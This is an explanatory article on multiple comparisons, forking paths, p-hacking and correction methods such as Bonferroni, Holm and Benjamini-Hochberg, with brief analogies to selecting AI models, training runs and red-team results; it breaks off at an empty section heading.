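# Multiple comparisons and forking paths, and their analogues in AI training, evaluation and red-teaming

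## Why does testing many hypotheses make a false finding almost certain?

The multiple comparisons problem, also called multiplicity or the multiple testing problem, is that running many statistical tests on the same data produces more false findings. Each test has a small chance of finding an effect that isn't there, and with enough tests at least one such finding becomes very likely. John Tukey, Henry Scheffé and other statisticians worked on the problem in the 1950s, when a study might contain a handful of comparisons. A genetic study or a brain scan now contains many thousands. In a related problem, called forking paths, the researcher runs only one test but chooses it after seeing the data. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar situations when they compare many models on one benchmark, keep the best-scoring of many training runs, or red-team a model by sending it thousands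 of hostile prompts to see whether any succeeds. How much of the statistical reasoning applies to those cases depends on how it works in the simplest one.

### One test and its error rate

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Suppose a company gives a new pill to one group of patients and a sugar pill to another, then compares the average blood pressure of the two groups. The null hypothesis is that the new pill does nothing. Even if that is true, the averages will differ a little, because some patients have higher blood pressure than others and patients are assigned to groups at random. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. With a p-value of 0.03, a useless pill would produce a difference at least this large in three trials out of a hundred.

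The researcher rejects the null hypothesis and declares a "statistically significant" finding if the p-value is at or below a cutoff called the significance level, or alpha. Alpha is usually 0.05, though there is no mathematical reason to prefer that value. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, repeat a complaint by the mathematics professor George Cobb that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people use it because they were taught it in college.

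When the null hypothesis is true and the test's other assumptions hold, the p-value is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It is therefore at or below 0.05 in 5% of trials, and each of those trials produces a false positive, a result that indicates an effect where none exists. This threshold, alpha, is the false positive rate of one test that the researcher specified beforehand. It is not the probability that a particular finding is false, because the calculation assumes that there is no effect.

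Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that users of p-values often overlook an assumption behind the calculation, which is that nobody chose the p-value for presentation because it was small. If somebody did, a small p-value may reflect only that choice.

### From one test to many

Now let the company measure twenty outcomes instead of one: blood pressure, sleep, weight, reaction time and so on. Suppose that the pill affects none of them and that the outcomes are unrelated, so that the tests are independent. One test correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − alpha. All m tests correctly find nothing with probability (1 − alpha) multiplied by itself m times. In every other case there is at least one false positive, so

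P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − alpha)^m

At alpha = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive in twenty tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false positive more likely than not, and with a hundred the chance is 99.4%. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where the "family" is the set of tests considered together. If the pill has real effects on some outcomes, m counts only the outcomes on which it has none.

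Researchers can easily run more tests than they notice. In an experiment with three factors, the standard analysis tests each factor, the interaction between each pair, and the interaction among all three, which makes seven tests. By the formula, the chance of at least one false positive is 30%, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the same figure for this kind of design.

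The expected number of false positives is m times alpha, which is one for twenty tests and five for a hundred. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, because averages add even when the quantities are related. The family-wise error rate does depend on how the tests are related. If the company's twenty outcomes are really one outcome recorded twenty times, the chance of at least one false positive is only 5%, but in those 5% of trials all twenty tests give false positives, so the average is still one per trial. Real data usually lie between this extreme and independence. When tests are positively dependent, fewer studies have any false positives, but those that do have more of them. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one false positive never exceeds m times alpha.

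A stricter cutoff reduces the number of false positives, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of tests. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* gives the example of a brain scan with 100,000 tests and a cutoff of 0.001, which is fifty times stricter than the usual 0.05. About 100 false positives would still be likely.

### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. The usual analysis divides the scanned volume into small cubes (voxels) and tests each one for a change in signal while the subject performed a task. A typical scan of a person contains about 130,000 voxels. In 2009 and 2010, a group of psychologists led by Craig Bennett used a dead salmon to show the effect of running that many tests. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem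 Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes the subject as a mature salmon about 18 inches long, weighing 3.8 pounds and "not alive at the time of scanning". Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reports that it had come from a fish market an hour earlier.

The researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to the salmon and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They later gave human volunteers the same task. The photographs came in twelve blocks of ten seconds, each followed by twelve seconds of rest, while the scanner recorded 140 images of the whole volume in just under six minutes. (An earlier poster gives a slightly different schedule, with fifteen photographs.) Standard software then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. The team set the cutoff at p < 0.001, with no correction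 for the number of tests, and ignored any group of fewer than three voxels.

Two clusters of "active" voxels appeared, one of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in the upper spinal column. Bennett and colleagues' 2009 poster reports 16 significant voxels out of 8,064 tested. At a cutoff of 0.001, about eight would be expected by chance alone, and if the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one would be above 99.9%. Sixteen is twice the expected number, but this is less odd than it sounds because false positives tend to occur in clumps. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and the processing blurred them together further, so many scans would have no false positives and a few would have a lot. The analysis also did not account for the similarity between successive images, which may have made the p-values somewhat too small.

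The team then ran the same comparison twice more with formal corrections. One limited the family-wise error rate to 0.05, and the other limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared findings that are false, to 0.05. No voxels were significant under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed both limits to 0.25.

A dead fish makes a good test because its null hypothesis is beyond dispute, whereas a sceptic could suppose that some of the 16 voxels in a living subject were responding to the photographs. The experiment showed that an analysis then in regular use could find activity where there was none. It was only one scan of one animal, so it doesn't show how many published findings about human brains are false. In a survey of papers from 2008, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the relevant fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple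 comparisons. The share ranged from 60% to 75% in four other journals, and at one conference poster session it was 9 presentations out of 42. Researchers who left out the correction often relied on a strict cutoff and a minimum cluster size. The team objected that the same cutoffs were used for searches of 15,000 voxels and of 45,000. At a cutoff of 0.001, those searches should produce 15 and 45 false positives, so one cutoff cannot be right for both.

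The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh, then think. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *Go Figure* that writers outside the field, and some within it, wrongly cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. They partly blame the original paper's only figure, which shows the fish before correction, while the empty result after correction appears only in the text. They scanned another salmon, using a flashing checkerboard as the stimulus, and again found clusters without the correction and none with it.

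### The best of many scores

Bennett and colleagues also distinguish false positives from a second problem, exaggerated effect sizes. Suppose a researcher picks out the voxels that correlate most strongly with some behaviour, then reports how strong the correlation is in those voxels. The reported figure will be too high even if the correlation is real, because voxels whose correlation was inflated by noise were more likely to be selected.

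The same thing happens whenever someone picks the candidate with the highest score on a noisy measure. For example, twenty AI models might all be able to answer exactly 70% of questions correctly on an endless test. On a finite test, each model's score differs from 70% by a random amount, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of, say, one percentage point. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, luck alone will raise the top score to about 71.9% on average, even though the model that gets it is no better than the others.

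That overstatement is the expected maximum of m normal draws, and it has no simple exact formula. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the values that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler published for small m: 0.85 standard deviations for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* supplies the larger ones, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Set beside the figures for independent tests at alpha = 0.05, they look like this:

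| Tests or candidates (m) | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives | Overstatement of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 2.51 |

The overstatement grows roughly as √(2 ln m), where ln is the natural logarithm, because the bell curve's tail thins out about as fast as e^(−x²/2). The best of m draws should be near the value x that only one draw in m reaches. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/m and solving for x gives √(2 ln m).

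*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof that the expected maximum can never exceed this value. Call the draws X₁ to X_m, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and take any positive number d. The exponential of d times the largest draw is at most the sum of the exponentials of d times every draw. Each term in that sum has the expected value e^(σ²d²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by d then gives

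E[max] ≤ (ln m)/d + σ²d/2

and the choice d = √(2 ln m)/σ makes the right-hand side equal to σ√(2 ln m). No step requires the draws to be independent. For small m the bound is loose, at 2.45 for twenty candidates and 3.03 for a hundred, so it is a better guide to the rate of growth than to the actual figure. The growth is very slow. Ten billion candidates bring the overstatement only to about 6.4 standard deviations.

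The winner's score is overstated most when all the candidates are equally good, because when they differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, multiplies the overstatement by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. If λ is one half, the expected overstatement for twenty candidates drops from 1.87 to 1.32 standard deviations of the noise. Errors shared by all the candidates also reduce the overstatement. For example, if the test happens to contain easy questions, every model's score rises together and the order does not change.

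If each score is right on average before anyone selects, the winner's average overstatement is never below zero. Ben-Haim explains why by comparing the winner with the truly best candidate. The winner's score is at least as high as that candidate's, and its true quality is at most as high. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by at least as much as the truly best candidate's score does, and that candidate's overstatement averages zero. It is still reasonable to choose the top scorer, which in the example above is as good a choice as any, but it is a mistake to believe its score.

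A pass mark can distort a score even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language models that propose changes to themselves and keep those that measure well. It considers a single change that makes the model worse by an amount e, measured with noise whose standard deviation is also e. The average error over all measurements is zero, but the loop accepts the change only when the measurement shows a gain. When that happens, the measurement is too high by about 1.53e on average, so the loop records an average gain of roughly half of e for a change that made the model worse by e.

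### What the cases have in common

The useless pill, the salmon and the twenty models all combine a small error rate per try, many tries, and a rule of reporting only the successes. Each of these contributes to the problem. If the company had tested one outcome, its risk would have stayed at 5%. If a reader can see all 8,064 tests on the salmon, 16 hits when eight were expected are not very surprising.

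The error rate per try matters most, because many tries do no harm if none of them can produce a false positive. Someone who tries ten thousand keys in a lock and reports only the one that opened it hides how rare working keys are, but the finding is still true. Searches through AI models, prompts and analyses can resemble either the salmon scan or the search for a key. A long search is a reason to demand stronger evidence only to the extent that a hit can be false.

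## How can a single analysis be a multiple comparison?

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value may be wrong even when a researcher runs only one test, is honest, and had the hypothesis before seeing the data. A researcher who tests twenty outcomes can count the tests and correct for them, but one who runs a single test and reports p = 0.03 seems to have nothing to correct. The paper's title comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a labyrinth of branching futures.

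Their argument starts from the definition of the p-value, which is a probability over all the data sets the researcher might have collected if there were no effect. Calculating it therefore requires knowing how the researcher would have analyzed each one. If other data would have led to a different test, the calculation has to include that test's false positives too.

### One test, several possible tests

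Let y stand for the data and T for the test statistic, the number from which the p-value comes. If only one test is possible, its result is T(y). Usually there are choices to make, such as which participants to leave out, how to code their answers, which groups to compare and which other variables to adjust for. Let φ stand for all of these together. A test that the researcher fixed in advance is

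T(y; φ)

and a test whose form depends on the data is

T(y; φ(y))

Both can give exactly the same number on the one data set that exists, but they differ in what the researcher would have done with other data.

Suppose a drug trial includes equal numbers of men and women, and the drug does nothing for either. A researcher who decides beforehand to test only the women has a 5% chance of a false positive. A second researcher looks at the averages, notices that the drug seems to make more difference among the women, and tests only them. This researcher would have tested the men if they had shown the larger difference. If both groups are equally noisy, the larger difference also has the smaller p-value, so the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value would give the same chance, although this researcher ran only one test. A third researcher,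 who also runs one test but picks the group by tossing a coin, has a 5% chance of a false positive.

The general rule follows from numbering the possible analyses and writing φ(y) = j when the data lead the researcher to analysis j:

False positive rate = Σⱼ P(φ(y) = j and analysis j is significant)

If the researcher fixed the analysis in advance, the sum has a single term, alpha. It also equals alpha if the choice of analysis is unrelated to the results, as with the coin. The sum can't exceed the family-wise error rate for the whole set of possible analyses, and it reaches that maximum if the researcher's choices lead to a significant analysis whenever one exists.

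P-hacking, or fishing, means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting that one. Gelman and Loken write it as T(y; φ_best(y)), where φ_best(y) is the analysis that gives the strongest result on the data y. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), their revised version of the argument, holds that researchers who run a single data-dependent test get "the same effect as if they had deliberately fished". The formula implies that an equal effect is the worst case, and the usual effect may be smaller.

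Gelman had called such research "fishing expeditions" and came to regret it. The phrase suggests that researchers knowingly try one comparison after another, which he and Loken have no reason to think is common. It also reassures researchers who know they did not do this. When critics raise multiple comparisons, these researchers reply that they ran only one analysis, but they do not usually claim to have settled every detail of it beforehand.

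For the same reason, a full count of the tests someone ran is not enough. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they conducted, and which ones. Gelman, who sat on the committee behind the statement, proposed that it also ask what their choices would have been "had the data been different". A reader of his blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* gives an example. A trial compares three doses of a drug and also records each patient's sex. The researchers notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and test that difference. There are six combinations of dose and sex, so they could have noticed and tested a difference between any of fifteen pairs.

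### Red shirts and strong arms

In 2013, the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in the menstrual cycle. Their theory was that people associate shades of red with sexual interest, which left many choices in the analysis open. They counted red and pink together, but a difference in either color alone would also have supported the theory. They took days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile, whereas a US government health website gives days 10 to 17. They compared those days with all the others, but a study of ovulation and voting by Kristina Durante and colleagues, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest.

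Beall and Tracy had two samples, 100 volunteers from the internet and 24 students, and found the pattern in both. If they had found it in only one, they could have explained this by the age difference between the groups. Three colour groupings, two fertile windows, two comparison periods and three samples (volunteers, students or both) already allow 36 analyses. These overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 36 independent tests, but the researchers also had to decide whom to exclude. Nine of the 24 students did not meet the study's own rule about how far they had to be from the start of menstruation, and the researchers kept them in. They excluded 31% of all the women who took part for giving answers about their cycles that were not precise or confident enough.

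Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis suggested by earlier research, and that using days 6 to 14 was standard in their field. Gelman and Loken accept that they did not fish for results. But one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and the theory does not determine which one to test. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, the researchers could have used Durante's comparison period and truthfully said that they were following the literature.

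A 2013 paper on physical strength and politics, by Michael Petersen of Aarhus University and colleagues, reports that stronger men are more inclined to favour economic policies in their own interest, so that strong rich men oppose redistribution and strong poor men support it. The team measured strength by upper-arm circumference, and in two of the three samples the men were students. Arm size on its own had no significant relation to views on redistribution. The significant result was an interaction, meaning that the relation differed with socioeconomic status. Gelman and Loken point out that a simple relation in either direction would also have made a good story. If neither had appeared, the team could have looked at other interactions, such as one with having older siblings, a factor that evolutionary psychologists take seriously.

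Petersen's team then had to decide how to measure political views. In the American sample, the interaction was not significant on the scale they had used in Denmark. Two of the questions proved unreliable among Americans, and when the team removed them the interaction became significant. Dropping unreliable questions is reasonable, but nobody knows whether the team would have dropped them if the full scale had given the desired result. The team also had to choose what to adjust for. Among students, arm size may partly reflect age, and in both student samples the simple relation with arm size disappears once the model includes age. In the published analysis, the team did not check whether age could also explain the interaction.

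Gelman and Loken have not shown that either finding is false, or that the researchers would have analysed other data differently. They infer the different analyses from the lack of a preregistered plan (a public record of the analysis, filed before researchers see the data) and from the different choices of similar teams. They guess that a replication with a fixed protocol would have only about a 5% chance of a significant result, but they did not run one. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl ran such a replication of their own work. They had found that political extremists tended to see shades of grey as closer to black or white, and before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a large new sample with a fixed analysis. They had a 99% chance of a significant result if their first estimate was right, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59).

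Forking paths are most serious when effects are small and measurements are noisy, as in all of these studies. If an effect were large and precisely measured, most reasonable analyses would find it, so the choice among them would matter little.

### From 5% to 61%

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations in *False-Positive Psychology*, before Gelman and Loken's work, to estimate how much such choices can raise the false-positive rate. They call the choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They generated 15,000 random samples with no effect, starting from an experiment with two groups of 20 people. They left up to four decisions open and counted how often at least one of the resulting analyses was significant.

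| Decision left open | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: use either of two correlated measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Sample size: if the first test fails, add 10 people per group and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Gender: ignore it, adjust for it, or report an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
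| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

None of these decisions looks serious on its own. If their effects were independent, all four together would produce a false positive about 36% of the time. The actual rate is 60.7%, because the options multiply. For example, three versions of the outcome at two sample sizes make six tests, and each further decision multiplies that number. About eighteen independent tests would produce the same false-positive rate. The stricter cutoff of 0.01 lowers the rate, but it is still more than four times the 5% that the usual cutoff is supposed to guarantee.

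Checking the results while data come in raises the false positive rate more than many researchers assume. In another simulation, the researcher started with 10 people per group and tested after adding each further person per group, stopping after finding a significant result or reaching 50 per group. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data.

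They also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their birth dates, than those who heard the instrumental (p = 0.040). But the researchers had actually tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song. They had also checked for significance after about every ten students and collected a dozen or so other measures. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33. As with the dead salmon, the null hypothesis was clearly true.

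The 61% figure applies to a researcher who tries everything and reports whatever works. For forking paths, it is the upper limit with these four decisions. Researchers who let theory guide them will fall somewhere between 5% and 61%, but the simulation doesn't estimate where. It also leaves out many common decisions. For example, in about thirty articles that measured reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers used different rules for discarding responses as "too slow", including cutoffs from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds.

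### Many teams, one data set

Several projects have measured how much reasonable analyses differ by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain, and all 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers. Two raters judged skin tone from photographs. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, submitted final analyses after commenting on one another's methods and having a chance to revise their own.

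The teams reported odds ratios, here the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant difference against dark-skinned players and nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of the analyses explained little of the variation in the estimates.

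Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did something similar with brain scans. They collected fMRI data from 108 people making decisions about gambles (described in the data paper *fMRI data of mixed gambles*). Seventy teams then answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a brain region showed significant activity related to some feature of the task. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84%, depending on the question. On five questions, between a fifth and two-fifths of the teams said yes. The commentary adds that a yes-or-no format itself creates disagreement. Two teams with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 give opposite answers even though their results are nearly the same.

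Agreement between analysts can also be fairly high. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups and individuals analysed the same data from a method that measures brain activity with near-infrared light. At least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

In the largest of these projects in social science, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates and conclusions varied widely, and their prior beliefs explained very little of the variation. Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked more closely at the researchers' own views on immigration. According to a summary in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), among the 42 teams with a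 stated position, those that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for the welfare state, and those that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The average gap between the two groups was 2.8 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

The two findings are compatible, because groups can differ on average even when most of the variation lies within them. The gap was also modest, at 0.6 on the z scale, where an estimate needs to be about 2 from zero to be statistically significant. Nobody assigned the researchers their opinions, so the gap does not prove that those opinions caused it.

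A spread like this shows uncertainty that a single paper would not. The usual margin of error covers only chance variation between samples, and the red-card teams all had the same sample. But the spread doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows the true answer. The twenty teams that found a significant result may all be right or all be wrong. Their results don't count as twenty replications, because a chance pattern in those players' records would mislead most of the teams at once.

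Teams can also differ without anyone having made a mistake. One team might ask whether referees treat dark- and light-skinned players in the same position, such as defenders, differently, while another asks about all players together without adjusting for position. Both answers can be correct. The sociologist Per Engzell made related points about the immigration project, and Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers need to specify hypotheses carefully. They add that the project was meant to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test.

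A wide spread in results does not show that any team followed forking paths, because the teams would have disagreed even if each had fixed its analysis before opening the file. In Gelman and Loken's notation, these projects measure how much T(y; φ) changes with φ, but not whether φ depended on y. They do show that defensible analyses of the same data can give different results. In the red-card project, twenty analyses gave a significant result and nine did not, so a researcher who wanted either outcome could have chosen a defensible analysis that produced it.

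### Rubin's objection

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that analyses nobody ran should not count against the one a researcher did run. He compares counting them to making a choice in our universe and then having to account for other choices in alternative universes.

Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, accepts the argument under Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach, which treats the significance level as an error rate over many repetitions of a study. His example is a researcher who makes three decisions after seeing the data: whether to drop a question from a scale, whether to transform skewed scores and whether to include a control variable. These decisions allow eight possible tests, and Rubin puts the false positive rate at 33.66%. On Ronald Fisher's reading, however, a p-value measures the evidence in the current sample, so only the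 tests the researcher performed matter and the forking paths problem does not arise.

The 33.66% figure is too high for most such cases. It is the family-wise error rate for eight independent tests, 1 − 0.95⁸. A researcher who runs only one of the eight tests on each sample reaches that rate only if their decisions always lead to a significant test when there is one. Someone who transforms scores because they are skewed, without looking at the result, may stay close to 5%, like the researcher who tossed a coin.

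Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, goes further and defends the 5% within the Neyman–Pearson approach. Suppose a researcher adjusts for a variable because it turned out to correlate with the outcome, and then makes a claim about the adjusted analysis alone. Rubin argues that this claim refers to an imaginary series of studies in which the researcher always makes the adjustment, and in that series the false positive rate is 5%. The rate would be higher only for a joint claim that a significant result in either analysis could support. Rubin makes the same point against Simmons and colleagues. Their 61% is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of analyses, and researchers seldom make claims about the whole set.

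Gelman and Loken can answer with the drug trial. If the drug is useless and the second researcher always tests the women, 5% of the tests will be false positives. But this researcher tests the women only when they show the larger difference, and 9.75% of those tests will be false positives. The higher rate applies to the results readers see, because they never see the women analyzed in trials where the men looked more promising. Fisher's reading does not avoid this problem. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because small p-values are rare when the null hypothesis is true, and choosing analyses by how promising they look makes them less rare.

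Rubin agrees that selective reporting can mislead and does not defend it. He regards the resulting mistake as a theoretical error, in which researchers misinterpret a difference that may well be real. He suggests that the Beatles result could be a true positive that was misinterpreted in this way. That is hard to accept, because the students' ages were fixed before they heard anything and the songs were assigned at random, so there was no real difference for the test to detect.

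Researchers can also admit that different data would have led them to a different analysis, and still maintain that a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this position, provided the researchers give up the claim that a result this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

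## How do statistical corrections pay for breadth, and what do they cost?

The usual way to correct for many tests is to make each one harder to pass. This prevents false positives, but it also causes researchers to miss real effects, and the available methods differ in how they trade one error against the other. Suppose a study runs ten tests and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

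0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.021, 0.041, 0.11, 0.27, 0.55, 0.83

Without a correction, the researchers would report six findings at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate. The researcher divides alpha by the number of tests, m, and compares every p-value with the result. Here the new cutoff is 0.05/10 = 0.005, which leaves two findings, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004.

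The proof uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. (The sum counts any overlap more than once, so it can be too high but not too low.) Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Each of those tests has a chance of at most alpha/m of producing a false positive, so

P(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × alpha/m ≤ alpha

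The cutoffs don't have to be equal. The same proof works for any cutoffs that add up to alpha, provided the researcher sets them before seeing the data.

Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with alpha/m, the next with alpha/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, 0.001 is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, 0.004 is below 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and 0.006 is below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The fourth p-value, 0.012, is above 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so the researcher stops with three findings.

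The looser cutoffs are safe because every finding before Holm's method makes its first mistake is a real effect, and there are only m − m₀ real effects. At least m₀ hypotheses therefore remain when the first mistake happens, so the cutoff is at most alpha/m₀. A mistake requires one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value that small, and by the union bound the chance of this is at most alpha. Holm's method thus gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, under the same assumptions, and never gives fewer findings. Besides simplicity, Bonferroni's method has the small advantage of also keeping the expected number of false positives at or below alpha.

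### Benjamini and Hochberg

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead. This is the proportion of findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the study, counting the proportion as zero when there are no findings.

In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with alpha × k/m, where m is the number of tests. The researcher then finds the highest-ranked p-value that is at or below its threshold, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. The table shows all three methods.

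| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005, pass | 0.0050, pass | 0.005, pass |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005, pass | 0.0056, pass | 0.010, pass |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005, fail | 0.00625, pass | 0.015, pass |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005, fail | 0.0071, fail and stop | 0.020, pass |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005, fail | – | 0.025, pass |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005, fail | – | 0.030, fail |
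| 7 | 0.11 | 0.005, fail | – | 0.035, fail |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.005, fail | – | 0.040, fail |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.005, fail | – | 0.045, fail |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005, fail | – | 0.050, fail |
| Findings | | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure finds the largest p-value that passes its cutoff and counts it and all smaller ones as findings, whereas Holm's starts from the smallest and stops at the first that fails. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0205, it would have missed its cutoff of 0.020 but still counted as a finding under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, because the fifth passes.

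The cutoffs come from a rough estimate of the share of false findings. If the researcher reports every result with a p-value at or below 0.021, ten tests should produce at most 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 false positives on average. Five results meet that cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.21/5, or 4.2%. Extending the list to 0.041 would raise the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which is over the limit.

Which error rate to limit depends on how the findings will be used. If one false finding would have serious consequences, as when a regulator approves a drug or physicists announce a particle, the family-wise error rate is the right one. If the findings are leads for further study, a few false ones do little harm, and the false discovery rate is more suitable. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, make this distinction between the final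 and screening stages of a search. A screen that always produced twenty findings, one of them false, would have a false discovery rate of 5% and a family-wise error rate of 100%.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over studies, so more than 5% of the findings in a particular list may be false. If none of the effects is real, every finding is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false finding.

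### The price in lost power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. Suppose each of the ten tests has 80% power at a cutoff of 0.05. For a standard two-sided test, the true effect is then 2.80 standard errors from zero. The Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005 requires an estimate at least 2.81 standard errors from zero, which estimates of this effect will reach only about half the time. If all ten effects are real, the researchers can expect to find eight without the correction and five with it.

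They can recover the lost power by collecting more data. The same calculation gives the following figures for larger families:

| Tests | Bonferroni cutoff | Power with the original sample | Sample needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1 times the original |
| 10 | 0.005 | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 25% | 2.4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.4% | 5.0 times |

A study with a fixed sample size loses nearly all its power in a very broad search. If the sample can grow, a million tests need only five times as much data as one. Like the overstatement of the best score, the distance from zero that a result must reach to be significant grows roughly as √(2 ln m), where m is the number of tests. The required sample size grows as the square of that distance, so it rises only with the logarithm of m.

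### Tests that are related

The union bound holds no matter how the tests are related, so Bonferroni's and Holm's methods need no assumption about dependence. But they can be stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If ten tests are nearly copies of one another, the true family-wise error rate under Bonferroni is close to 0.5%, and the researchers lose power for almost no benefit. Zbyněk Šidák's variant is exact for independent tests, but with ten tests it only raises the cutoff from 0.005 to 0.0051.

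Permutation tests can account for correlations between tests. The researcher shuffles the labels that say, for example, which patients received the drug, reruns all the tests, and records the smallest p-value. After many shuffles, the corrected cutoff is the value that only 5% of the recorded p-values fall below. Shuffling breaks any link between the drug and the outcomes but preserves the correlations among the outcomes.

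Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which tests tend to err in the same direction. They also gave a version that holds under any dependence, which divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests, this sum is 2.93, and the stricter cutoffs leave only one finding in the example, fewer than Bonferroni's correction leaves. Guarding against every possible dependence can therefore lose more findings than the looser error rate gains.

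### Tests that arrive one at a time

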